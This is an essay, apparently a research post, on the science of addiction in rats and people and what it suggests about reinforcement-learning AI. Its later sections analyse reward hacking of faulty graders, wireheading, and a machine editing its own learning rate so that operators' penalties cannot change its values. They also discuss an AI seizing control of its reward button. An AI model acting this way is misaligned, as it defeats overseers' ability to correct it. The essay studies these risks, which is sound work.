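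A minority of rats do choose cocaine, and Redish cites work suggesting that these same rats will endure a shock to get it. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, a follow-up to the saccharin study, fewer than 15% of the heaviest past users still chose cocaine over sugar when hungry. That is close to the 17% of rats that met all three of Deroche-Gamonet's criteria.

Company draws rats away from drugs at least as well as sugar does. In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between a lever that delivered a drug and one that opened a door to another rat. The rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, according to *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary from NIDA, the US drug-abuse institute where the researchers worked. The preference held even in rats that scored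 high on addiction tests like Deroche-Gamonet's. It weakened when the researchers delayed the door's opening or punished the rats for choosing it.

The choice also affected later craving. Rats that simply lost access to methamphetamine pressed for it more often as time passed. Between day 1 and day 45 of abstinence, their presses in half an hour rose from about 25 to 38 among females and from 15 to 32 among males. Among rats that had given up the drug for company, females went from 19 to 27 and males from 20 to 25, which the researchers did not count as a real increase. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* may help explain why company can compete with the drug. When researchers let rats reactivate the neurons that social contact had switched on, the rats worked to do it, much as Olds's rats worked for current.

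Alcohol is an exception. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, rats chose alcohol over company almost every time, whether the other rat was a cagemate or a stranger, and whether the rat choosing normally lived alone or in a group. A second laboratory independently found the same. One major difference is that rats drink alcohol, whereas they took the other drugs through a vein, but nobody has yet shown that this explains the exception.

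### Rat Park

The best-known experiment on surroundings and drugs dates from the late 1970s, when the psychologist Bruce Alexander and his colleagues at Simon Fraser University built an enclosure with about 200 times the floor area of a standard cage. They filled it with rats of both sexes and things to explore, and it became known as Rat Park. These rats and others in solitary cages could drink plain water or a morphine solution, sweetened to hide its bitter taste. In one condition, caged males drank 19 times as much morphine as males in the park. Gage and Sumnall (2018), in *Rat Park*, trace how the finding became popular with the public as proof that environment causes addiction.

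Attempts to repeat Alexander's experiment had mixed results. In *Environment Is Not the Most Important Variable in Determining Oral Morphine Consumption in Wistar Rats*, Petrie (1996) found that rats in both kinds of housing drank less morphine than Alexander's had, and suspected a genetic difference between the batches of rats. In *Influence of Housing Conditions on the Acquisition of Intravenous Heroin and Cocaine*, Bozarth, Murray and Wise (1989) used injections, which removed the problem of taste. Isolation could affect how much heroin the rats took, but group-housed rats also learned to inject both heroin and cocaine.

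Even Alexander's own result may not mean that contented rats have no use for morphine. *“A Walk on the Wild Side” of Addiction* (2019) reports that the original researchers thought it more likely, though unproven, that the rats avoided morphine because being drugged in a busy colony would have harmed them socially. The experiments by Lenoir and Venniro are much better evidence, but they support the narrower claim that a rat is protected by having a good alternative immediately available in place of the drug. Venniro's rats chose company over the drug whether or not they normally lived with other rats.

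### How many people become dependent

The classic human figures come from *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994). It used interviews with a national sample of Americans aged 15 to 54 to calculate what share of those who had tried each drug had ever been dependent on it. *Probability and Predictors of Transition from First Use to Dependence on Nicotine, Alcohol, Cannabis, and Cocaine* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) used a larger survey to estimate the chance that a user would become dependent at any point in their life, including after the survey.

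| Drug | Anthony and colleagues: already been dependent | Lopez-Quintero and colleagues: lifetime chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | no estimate |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% |

The tobacco figures differ so much partly because the later survey counted people as cigarette smokers only if they had smoked at least 100, which excludes anyone who tried a few and stopped. The heroin figure is probably too low, since a household survey misses people who are in prison, homeless or dead. For cannabis, Leung, Chan and colleagues (2020) pooled newer studies in *What Is the Prevalence and Risk of Cannabis Use Disorders among People Who Use Cannabis?* and found that 13% of users were dependent and 22% met the criteria for some kind of cannabis use disorder.

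Dependence also tends to develop slowly. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated that cocaine users have about a 7% chance of becoming dependent in the first year of use and a 15% chance within ten years. Some people inherit protection, such as gene variants that make alcohol unpleasant. But for every drug in the table except tobacco, most people who try it never become dependent.

The Vietnam War produced something close to an experiment on people who become addicted. Heroin there was cheap and pure enough to smoke. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 Army enlisted men who had come home in September 1971. Almost half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam, and about one in five had been addicted. Only 5% of those who had been addicted became addicted again within about a year of coming home, and 12% within three years.

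Robins reported in *Vietnam Veterans' Rapid Recovery from Heroin Addiction* (1993) that about half of the formerly addicted veterans used heroin again after their return from Vietnam. Most of these men did not become readdicted, contrary to the common belief that one dose is enough to bring an addiction back.

Robins's data can't separate several possible explanations for the men's recovery. The men had left behind the places and people they associated with heroin, so the cues that had gained value in Vietnam were no longer there to prompt them. Heroin was also more expensive and harder to get at home, and they had jobs and families to return to. The soldiers also differed from the patients on whom doctors had based their pessimism, because clinic records leave out people who recover without help.

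### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

If only a minority of users become addicted, a theory has to explain both why drugs can take over and why they usually don't. The most influential attempt to explain the takeover in terms of reinforcement learning is from 2004, when Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, altered the temporal-difference rule. In his model a drug, like the laser on dopamine neurons, causes a surge of dopamine that adds to the error δ however well the learner expects it. Leaving aside a detail about how he discounts delayed rewards, his error is

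δ = max[ r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D ]

D is the surge, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so the error can never fall below D, however much the learner already expects.

In his simulations, the drug had an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of just 0.025. The table uses those numbers to compare a lever that gives the drug with one that gives food worth 1. Here α is ½ and γ is 1, as in the mouse example, and nothing of value follows the dose.

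| Press | Food: error δ | Food: value after | Drug: error δ | Drug: value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.025 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.513 | 0.769 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.032 | 1.009 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.992 | 0.025 | 1.021 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 2.184 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 13.434 |

For the first six presses, the learner values the two levers almost equally. After that, the food lever's value levels off at 1, while the drug lever's value rises by 0.0125 with every dose, without limit. It passes 2 on the 86th dose, so the learner would then value the drug lever above a lever that gives twice as much food.

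The drug's value keeps rising only because the error cannot fall below a minimum. If the drug instead just added 0.025 to the reward, its value would settle at 1.025, and it would be equivalent to a slightly more rewarding food.

Redish's model reproduces several facts about addiction. Early use is voluntary because the drug is rewarding, and compulsion develops later. Simulated users will still choose an alternative reward over the drug if it is large enough, which fits programs that pay drug users to stay abstinent, but the longer they have used the drug, the larger the alternative must be. They also respond less to price than simulated eaters do. Redish contrasts his model with the economists' theory of "rational addiction", in which users stay addicted because quitting hurts now and helps only later. In his model, users stay addicted because they have learned the wrong value for the drug.

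Redish did not believe that learned value in a real brain grows without limit. When he let each dose reduce dopamine's effectiveness by 1%, the values stayed finite and the simulated behavior was much the same.

### Testing the model

The model makes the unusual prediction that *blocking*, in which something an animal has already learned stops it from learning something new, should fail when the reward is a drug. Suppose a rat has heard a tone before food so often that the tone's value is 1. The experimenters now switch on a light together with the tone. The rat already expects a reward of 1, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the light gains no value, even though food reliably follows it. If the reward is a drug, the error can't drop below D, so the light should gain value every time.

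Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tried this with cocaine in 2007, and the rats showed blocking. A second test, which Redish describes, also went against the model. In a 2010 experiment by Marks and colleagues, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The researchers then removed one lever and reduced the doses from the other. In the model any dose adds value, so the remaining lever should have become more attractive. The rats didn't behave that way, and they seem to have noticed that the doses had shrunk.

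Redish replies that the model may describe addicts but not everyone else. He cites a 2014 study in which Jaffe and colleagues tested blocking with food and with nicotine. All of the rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. The reply is fair, and it fits the evidence that only a minority of animals lose control. But it narrows the theory a good deal. The claim that no learner can cancel the dopamine surge now applies only to a minority of learners, and the model doesn't explain what makes them different. Dezfouli and colleagues (2009), in *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction*, instead revised the equations so that long exposure raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal. Their version allows blocking with cocaine.

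Until recently, nobody had tested the central claim directly in dopamine neurons. In *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) recorded from single dopamine neurons while rats heard one tone that predicted sugar water and another that predicted remifentanil, a very short-acting opioid. If the runaway account were right, the drug's tone should have come to produce a much bigger response. The responses to the two tones did not differ across 21 neurons, although the rats would work harder for the drug than for the sugar water. In a second experiment, one sound predicted water and another predicted water plus the drug, and again most of the responses were alike.

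The exposed rats' dopamine neurons still differed from those of rats that had never had an opioid. They fired more at rest and responded more to nearly everything, including sugar and a tone that predicted nothing. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that opioids make the whole dopamine system more responsive. One exposed rat showed no special interest in the drug's cue, and its neurons looked like those of the unexposed animals.

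These results count heavily against Redish's model for opioids but are less decisive for cocaine. Remifentanil raised the neurons' firing slowly, over tens of seconds, which is not much like the sharp burst that the model treats as an error.

### Wanting without liking

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge offer a different explanation of addiction, which separates *liking*, the pleasure a reward gives, from *wanting*, the pull of the reward and its cues, which they call *incentive salience*. Researchers can measure liking even in rats, which lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. As Redish recounts, Robinson and Berridge found that changing dopamine affected how strongly rats sought a reward but not the faces they made when they got it. Changing opioid signals did affect the faces. In their theory, repeated drug use sensitizes the dopamine system, so wanting grows while liking stays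 the same or fades. This would explain why some users say they no longer enjoy a drug but can't stop taking it.

The two accounts overlap. Redish points out that learned value guides choice and so corresponds to wanting, not liking, and his equations have no term for pleasure. The accounts differ on the source of the excess wanting. In Redish's model the brain stores it as learned value, which grows with each dose, whereas in the other account the brain multiplies a cue's pull when the animal meets it, by an amount that depends on the animal's current state.

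A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge, *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, favors the second idea. Rats learned that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they shrank from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although the salt had always tasted foul to them. A stored value that changes only through experience could not have changed so quickly. A planner could have done the same by imagining the salt and reevaluating it, so the experiment doesn't rule out a model-based explanation.

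The general gain that Lehmann and colleagues found looks more like Robinson and Berridge's sensitization than Redish's runaway value. But it also amplified responses to sugar, so it is less selective than Robinson and Berridge's theory would suggest.

### What comes from the signal and what comes from the body

A wrong reward signal is enough to produce some features of addiction in a learner. The learner will overvalue whatever produces the false signal, value the cues that come before it, and seek it out again when those cues return. None of this requires habit. Redish observes that someone who robs a convenience store for drug money is not carrying out a well-practised routine. That person is planning, based on too high an estimate of the drug's value.

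Other features of addiction depend on having a body, so they don't apply directly to software. In tolerance, cells adapt to a drug, so the same dose has less effect. In withdrawal, the adapted body suffers when the drug is gone. Koob (2004) describes addiction as a shift from taking a drug because it rewards to taking it because it relieves distress, which may explain most heavy use of alcohol or opioids. According to models that Redish reviews, rats pressing a lever for cocaine often behave as if they were topping up the level in their blood. The speed of delivery also matters. *Neural circuit selective for fast but not slow dopamine increases* notes that people who smoke or inject a drug tend to become addicted more often and more severely than people who swallow it.

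Addictive drugs can also poison users and impair their thinking, and either effect may interrupt their pursuit of the drug. A very drunk person, for example, is bad at hiding alcohol from others. By contrast, a machine that came to overvalue something would keep all its abilities while pursuing it.

Animals and people value a reward of size r after a delay d at roughly r/(1 + kd), where k measures how impatient they are. With k at 1 per day, a reward of 1 today is worth more than a reward of 2 in three days, which is worth only 2/4 = 0.5. If both are delayed by another ten days, the larger reward is worth more, at 2/14 (about 0.14) compared with 1/11 (about 0.09). A smoker can therefore sincerely plan to quit next week and still light up when next week comes. The standard discount factor in machine learning, γ, reduces value by the same proportion at every step, so it never produces this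 reversal. A machine built that way would not have the human addict's conflict between resolutions and cravings, and would be less likely to ask for help.

### What an engineered learner would do

Overvaluing a source that gives too much reward is the part of addiction that should carry over to an engineered learner. It requires only that learned value follows a signal and that the signal can be wrong, and both would be true of such a learner. The runaway growth in Redish's model probably would not carry over, because the fault would be in the reward r, as it is when a program writes its own reward, and not in the error δ. If a faulty grading program gave 1.5 points for a trick and 1 for honest work, the trick's value would settle at 1.5, which is still enough for the machine to prefer it every time. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy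 and Munir, 2018) adapts Redish's approach to programs that play the game Snake.

Unlike an electrode, a drug is already present in a person's environment, and the person only has to try it. Anything that makes a grader give more reward than the work deserves would be a drug in this sense, and a capable learner would probably find some by accident while doing ordinary work.

The machine would not have tolerance or withdrawal, which are a large part of what keeps people addicted. If the operators repaired the reward, negative prediction errors would lower the source's learned value as the machine kept using it, and the machine would not fall ill. But it would also lack most of what keeps people and rats from becoming addicted. Rats gave up cocaine for sugar and company because their reward function covers those too. A machine whose reward function covers one narrow thing is closer to a rat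 alone with a lever. Builders could supply rival rewards, though Venniro's results suggest that these would have to arrive promptly to be of much use.

In the 1994 survey, fewer than a quarter of people who had tried heroin or cocaine had become dependent, and only about one rat in six met all three of Deroche-Gamonet's criteria after months of cocaine. These rates suggest that a single encounter with a false source of reward would seldom lead a learner to pursue it regardless of harm. A machine is likely to return to a source that gives too much reward, especially when its proper work brings little reward or brings it late, and to give that source up when something better is available. The human rates may understate how often machines would pursue such a source regardless of harm, because many people limit their drug use out of fear for their health, jobs or families, and an engineered learner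 would have no such fears unless someone had built them in.

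## People who know about a drug and decline it

Dependence rates describe only people who have tried a drug. Most adults have never tried heroin, although they have heard that it feels extraordinarily good. By itself, this is weak evidence that people don't simply pursue whatever they believe would bring the most reward, because heroin is also illegal, dangerous and, for most people, hard to find. Doctors who handle similar drugs every day are a better test.

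### Doctors with drugs within reach

Anesthesiologists routinely give patients fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, and propofol, which makes people unconscious for surgery. They know what these drugs do, and some divert them for their own use. In *Substance Use Disorder Among Anesthesiology Residents, 1975–2009*, Warner, Berge and colleagues (2013) searched training records, licensing actions and causes of death for 44,612 doctors who began training in the specialty in the United States. They found evidence that 384 of them (0.86%) had a substance use disorder during training. In the 242 cases where records identified the substance, 57% of the trainees had used intravenous opioids, mostly fentanyl, and 35% had used alcohol. If the other cases were similar, about one in 200 of all trainees had a detected problem with injected opioids.

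Warner and colleagues call their estimate of 2.16 cases per 1,000 trainees per year a lower bound, because program directors often failed to report cases and the specialty's certifying board had flagged a drug problem in only two of the 28 trainees who died of one. Even the highest survey estimate, 5.6 per 1,000 per year, comes to only about 2% over four years of training.

These figures don't show how many trainees tried a drug, since someone who injected fentanyl once and stopped would probably have left no record. In the 1994 survey of the general population, 23% of people who had tried heroin had become dependent. If the same share applied to trainees, a 0.5% rate of opioid problems would mean that roughly 2% had tried injecting. The true figure would be higher if problems were underreported, and lower if injected fentanyl causes dependence in a larger share of those who try it. Even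 so, more than nine in ten trainees probably never tried injecting.

*Substance Use Disorder in Physicians after Completion of Training in Anesthesiology* (Warner et al., 2020) followed 44,736 doctors who had finished anesthesiology training without a known substance use disorder. Of these, 601 later developed one, and the estimated risk over a 30-year career was 1.6%. The count includes only cases that reached the certifying board or ended in death.

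Those who did start fared badly. Among the trainees, the typical case began about two and a half years into training and was discovered four months later. An estimated 43% of the survivors relapsed within 30 years, and in 12 trainees the first sign of relapse was death. Among the doctors who developed a problem after training, 19% had died of it by the end of the study, and an estimated 38% of survivors would relapse over the same period of 30 years. All this happened to people who understood the pharmacology and stood to lose their careers, so knowledge seems to protect people much better before the first dose than after it. But the doctors who started may also have been unusually vulnerable, since at least 15% of the affected trainees had a history of substance problems before they began.

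Knowing a drug's dangers doesn't always keep people from taking the first dose either. *Fatal Administration of Propofol*, a forensic review, describes 30 accidental deaths from the drug, 23 of them among medical workers who had been using it recreationally. The follow-up by Warner's group cites an earlier analysis in which drug-related deaths were almost three times as common among anesthesiologists as among internists, who presumably also know the dangers but have less access to anesthetics. *The opioid epidemic and the current prevalence of substance use disorder* (2018) reports that cases among anesthesiology trainees had been rising since 2000 despite education and surveillance.

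Some of the doctors who abstain may be afraid of getting caught. Massachusetts General Hospital began random urine tests of anesthesiology residents in 2004. *Reducing the Incidence of Substance Use Disorders in Anesthesiology Residents* (Fitzsimons, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports four cases in 719 resident-years before testing and none in 1,002 resident-years after it began. The difference suggests a strong deterrent effect, but is based on only four cases. At the national rate that Warner and colleagues found, the hospital would have expected about two cases in the later period, with about a one-in-nine chance of having none.

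### The experience machine

The doctors may have abstained as much from fear of death or disgrace as from reluctance to change what they want. Nozick (1974) removed those fears in a thought experiment, *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a device that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes in their brains. He asked whether they should plug in for life, and expected most people to refuse. Many philosophers took the refusal as proof that people care about more than how their lives feel.

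The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of participants rejected the machine in a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, and 71% rejected it in a 2018 study by Hindriks and Douven that used a shorter description. But about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study had not accepted the scenario as described. For example, some worried that the machine would break down, although in the scenario it works perfectly.

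The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already living in such a machine, then asked if they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Only 13% wanted to leave if reality was a maximum-security prison, and 50% if it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Each version had just 24 students, so the difference between 54% and 50% is one student.

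De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, attributes such answers partly to *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever one already has, and partly to risk aversion. If people cared most about contact with reality, far more of the students should have chosen to leave the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that De Brigard only made status quo bias favor the machine instead of removing it.

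Weijers tried to remove the bias with a story about a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in the machine. Nearly all of his best experiences had happened there, and 54.5% of participants thought he should choose the machine. Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In that version, 73 of 81 participants chose reality. Of the other eight, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

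| Scenario | Share choosing reality |
|---|---|
| Original question | 84% |
| Shorter version | 71% |
| Already in the machine, real life not described | 54% |
| Already in the machine, real life in prison | 13% |
| Already in the machine, real life rich in Monaco | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 45.5% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 90% |

Most plausibly, people value reality but will trade it for enough pleasure, and they also favor the life they know. This status quo bias makes it harder for philosophers to tell what people think is good, but it is more interesting as evidence about learners. People's learned values come from the life they have led, and an alternative they have only heard described has never rewarded them, so a learner of this kind should tend to stay where it is. The same tendency could keep a machine on its reward channel if it had started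 there.

These are answers to a questionnaire, and nobody had to act on them. The experience machine also differs from an electrode or a drug because it simulates friends and achievements, while they can produce reward without either.

### Knowing about a reward without wanting it

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) distinguishes learning that uses observations to update beliefs about the world from learning that uses rewards to update desires. Someone who reads that heroin causes euphoria has learned a fact about heroin, but has not received the reward that would make them want it.

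Suppose a planner has a learned value of 5 for its work. It has never tried a drug that has a learned value of −2, because the planner associates drugs with illness and arrest. The drug would actually yield a reward of 50. The planner compares 5 with −2 and goes to work. It might even correctly report that the drug would yield 50, but its choice depends on the learned value of −2.

Now suppose that someone slips the planner a dose. With a learning rate of 0.5 and nothing of value afterward,

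δ = 50 − (−2) = 52

V(drug) ← −2 + 0.5 × 52 = 24

The next time the planner has a choice, it compares the drug's value of 24 with work's value of 5 and takes the drug. A slower learner, with a learning rate of 0.1, would go back to work after one accidental dose, because the drug's value would rise only to 3.2. A second dose would raise it to about 7.9, above the value of work.

A different planner might have a reward model that predicts from a description that the drug would yield a reward of 50. That planner would choose the drug without having tried it.

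| Situation | Value of work | Value of drug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug untried | 5 | −2 | Work |
| After one trial, learning rate 0.5 | 5 | 24 | Drug |
| Drug untried, but predictor infers its reward | 5 | 50 | Drug |

People are mostly like the planner that has to try the drug, but they can sometimes want things they have never enjoyed. A hungry person can want a new dish after reading a menu, and the salt-deprived rats in Robinson and Berridge's experiment rushed to a lever that had only been paired with disgustingly salty water. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes (2021) suggests that the learned part of the brain predicts that a plan will lead to eating salt, and the hypothalamus and brainstem then make the plan attractive if the body is low on salt. If he is right, a description of heroin may not make people want it because it contains little that these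 circuits can recognize as something the body needs.

Descriptions can still affect choices by linking an option to something the learner already likes or dislikes. A warning about overdose makes heroin less attractive because people already want to live. A teenager who thinks smoking will impress friends might try a cigarette without expecting to enjoy it.

### Blocking the reward in advance

Some people who have learned to want a drug take medicine that makes it unpleasant or weakens its effect. Disulfiram interferes with the breakdown of alcohol, so anyone who drinks while taking it soon has flushing, nausea and a pounding heart. Naltrexone blocks the brain's opioid receptors, so heroin doesn't have much effect. Doctors also prescribe naltrexone for heavy drinking.

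Disulfiram can change behavior without any new experience of alcohol, because the patient has been sick before and doesn't want to be sick again. Naltrexone removes most of the reward, so the learner has to take the drug again to learn that it is now worth less. If the planner's value for the drug has reached 24 and the drug now yields nothing, a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the value to 12, then 6, then 3. After those three doses, work is the better option again.

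A person who voluntarily takes disulfiram or naltrexone is acting against a desire they still have. This is hard to explain if people always pursue the largest reward they know about, but easy if they also want to keep a job or a marriage. Timing also helps, because a person can take a disulfiram tablet in the morning, when the evening's drink is far away and less tempting. A monthly injection of naltrexone replaces about thirty daily decisions with one. But someone who wants to drink next week can skip the tablets this week, and many patients do give up treatment.

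An engineered learner with the standard discount factor would not have this conflict between morning and evening. It could still have a reason to restrict its own later choices, because it might foresee that an experience would change its learned values and lead it to abandon its present goals.

### Do learners try to get reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that researchers have misunderstood what reward does. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it, so reinforcement learning does not generally produce "reward optimizers", defined as agents that would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends was probably thinking about the friends, the restaurant and the slice in front of them, and the experience makes those thoughts more influential. It would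 strengthen thoughts about reward only if the person had been having them.

Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot learns to care about trash. Later it discovers what the button does and realizes that if it pressed the button itself, it would want to press it again, and nobody would pick up the trash. Because it cares about trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead.

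A counterargument is that some reinforcement learning algorithms have been proven to eventually find the behavior that earns the most reward. Turner replies that if these theorems applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world for cocaine. The proofs require more thorough exploration than any real agent could manage, since an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself.

Critics replied that planning programs such as MuZero are designed to pursue reward, and that even model-free training can produce an agent that tracks reward. Suppose a program can pull one of two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A simple network without memory learns to pull left, and if training stops and the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling left. Now suppose a network with memory is trained on many such switches and given a record of its past rewards. It learns to look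 for whichever lever gives a reward, so it changes levers after a few unrewarded pulls even though its training has ended.

Some critics think that humans pursue reward but do it badly. A person considering the experience machine may picture a grieving family so vividly that decades of simulated pleasure hardly count in the decision. On this view, a more capable planner would add up future reward more accurately and enter the machine.

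In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's tendency to take each action. That excludes MuZero and brain-like AGI. He had earlier written that the main lessons probably also held for model-based learners, and the worked example suggests that some of those lessons do. MuZero maximizes *predicted* reward, which for an untried option could be −2 or 50, and planning doesn't correct a wrong prediction.

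The network with memory is a harder case for Turner because it has something like a general concept of reward, which it might apply to a source of reward it had never encountered. He concedes that training on many different tasks could encourage such a concept, because thinking about reward would help in all of them, while knowledge of mazes would help only in mazes. A general-purpose machine would probably be trained this way.

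### Weak and strong wireheading drives

Byrnes takes a position between Turner and the critics. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* distinguishes a *weak wireheading drive*, wanting more reward other things being equal, from a *strong wireheading drive*, wanting only reward. Byrnes thinks nearly all humans have the weak drive and almost none have the strong one, although he warns that pleasure may not correspond neatly to the brain's reward signal. He expects a similar mixture in model-based machines but is not certain.

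One of his reasons is that early predictors of a reward keep the credit for it. A child learns that candy is rewarding, and years later learns that it works by triggering certain signals in the brain. As in blocking, the thought of candy already predicts the reward, so the thought of brain signals gains no value. Also, if learning mainly gives credit to things that come slightly before a reward, the reward signal itself arrives too late to get much.

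This protection is incomplete, because early predictors of reward keep the credit only as long as they predict well. Suppose a grading program usually rewards good work but sometimes passes bad work that looks impressive. "Do what the grader will accept" then predicts reward more accurately than "do good work", so continued learning should shift value toward pleasing the grader. By 2025 Byrnes was stressing this danger, arguing that learning tends to fit a machine's desires ever more closely to the reward function, including its mistakes, although stopping the updates would create other problems.

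A weak drive for reward could also cause trouble. People with a weak drive for reward decline heroin because they would risk their health, freedom and families. A machine might be able to raise its own reward without sacrificing any of its other goals, and then even a slight preference for reward would be enough to make it do so.

### Avoiding an experience on purpose

Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this *deliberate incomplete exploration*, which means avoiding an experience because it would change what one wants. A rat that has never found the cocaine lever has also explored incompletely, but not deliberately. A learner can do so deliberately only if it understands its own learning well enough to foresee how an experience would change what it wants.

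An agent with a long-term goal will often have a reason to decline a drug that would change its desires. Byrnes imagines a man years into a campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug or a meditation course that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. The man would refuse, because he would stop campaigning if he were content. Byrnes considers such refusal a very strong default that has exceptions, since people sometimes welcome changes in their desires and call them growing wiser.

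It is hard to tell how much human refusal is of this kind. An anesthesiologist who declines fentanyl for fear of losing a medical license has a practical reason that wouldn't apply to a machine without a license. One who would decline even a safe, legal and free dose, because of what it would do to their priorities, is deliberately leaving the drug untried. Addiction records can't be used to tell these motives apart. The experience machine surveys come closer to isolating the second, since they remove most practical reasons to refuse and a majority still refuse. But responses to the reversed version suggest that much of the refusal is attachment to a familiar life.

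This kind of avoidance helps AI developers if the machine already has the goals they intended, because it will avoid experiences that would corrupt those goals. But if its goals are wrong, the same behavior lets it avoid the experiences that would correct them.

### A machine that can inspect, copy and edit itself

People can't look up their own reward function, but an engineered learner might be able to read the code for its own and perhaps run it on imagined situations. It could then calculate that writing to its reward memory would yield 50, a more precise figure than any doctor could give for fentanyl. This result need not motivate it to do so, but would if its planner used the calculated 50 in place of the learned value of −2. Builders might well allow that substitution, because a predictor that can judge an unfamiliar task from a description saves a lot of trial and error, but it would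 also remove much of the protection that people have.

Exploration is also cheaper for software. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a system, and each has one chance in 100,000 per day of stumbling on a way to trigger its own reward. The probability that at least one copy does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 10% per day

and about 95% over 30 days. A doctor who tries fentanyl doesn't change what other doctors want. If developers pool the copies' experience to train one shared set of values, a single copy's discovery could affect them all. On the other hand, a cautious machine could let a disposable copy try the reward channel, read the result, and delete the copy. It would learn what happened without changing its own desires, which is something no human can do.

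Self-editing would be a more exact version of naltrexone. A machine that expected to encounter the drug could set its learning rate for that experience to zero:

V(drug) ← −2 + 0 × 52 = −2

The machine would receive the reward without learning from it. But it could use the same edit against its operators. If they discovered that its work was harmful and began to penalize it, a zero learning rate would keep the value of that work at 5, however many penalties they gave. Quintin Pope makes a related point in a note to Turner's essay. An AI with no interest in pressing its reward button might still want control of the button, and may therefore seize it, to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values.

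If an engineered learner has earned reward only through its assigned work, and its values came mainly from experience, it would probably know about its reward channel for some time without using it. It is less likely to hold back if it has trained on many tasks that share little except the score, and much less likely if its predictor can infer reward from code. If many copies keep learning over a long deployment, at least one will probably try the channel, and that copy would be unlikely to stop without help. The most likely early sign of trouble is a learner that leaves its reward alone but resists attempts to change what it wants.

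## Parkinson's patients whose medication changes what they want

People with Parkinson's disease take medication to move more easily, and months or years later some of them badly want to gamble, shop, eat or have sex. An anesthesiologist who declines fentanyl can foresee how it might change their priorities, but these patients may not expect their medication to do so. Most are in late middle age or older and settled on their goals decades ago, so their treatment is a natural experiment on how an outside change to the reward system affects a mature learner.

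### What the drugs do to prediction errors

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that make dopamine, which leaves patients slow, stiff and shaky. The brain converts one common treatment, levodopa, into dopamine. *Dopamine agonists*, such as pramipexole and ropinirole, activate dopamine receptors directly.

In the monkey recordings, dopamine activity dipped when an expected reward failed to arrive, like a negative prediction error. A dopamine agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during such a dip, so the cells that receive the signal may not detect it.

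Suppose a slot machine costs 1 to play and pays out 8 one time in ten. A win is worth 7 and a loss −1, so a learner with an accurate signal comes to value a play at

0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.2

and leaves the machine alone. Now suppose a drug halves the effect of every negative error. The learned value V settles where the upward and downward changes balance:

0.1 × (7 − V) = 0.9 × ½ × (V + 1)

This gives a V of about 0.45, so the same machine now seems worth playing. A source that gives a reward of 1 every time would still have a value of 1, because it never produces a disappointment that the drug could mask. Missing dips should therefore distort gambling more than eating, since food is fairly reliable.

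In *By Carrot or by Stick*, Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004) tested whether medication has this effect on learning. Patients saw pairs of Japanese characters, chose one from each pair, and read "Correct!" or "Incorrect". In the easiest pair, character A was right 80% of the time and character B 20%. A person can master this pair by learning either to pick A or to avoid B. To find out which patients had learned, the researchers then paired A and B with other characters. Patients who had learned from success would keep picking A, and those who had learned from failure would keep avoiding B.

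Patients on medication did relatively better at picking A, and patients off it did relatively better at avoiding B. Each group had only nine patients, and the overall pattern was statistically significant but neither difference alone was. A second task with 25 patients gave the same pattern, and this time the difference in avoidance was barely significant. Single failures also influenced medicated patients less. During training, 49% of their switches between characters came right after they saw "Incorrect", compared with 62% for unmedicated patients.

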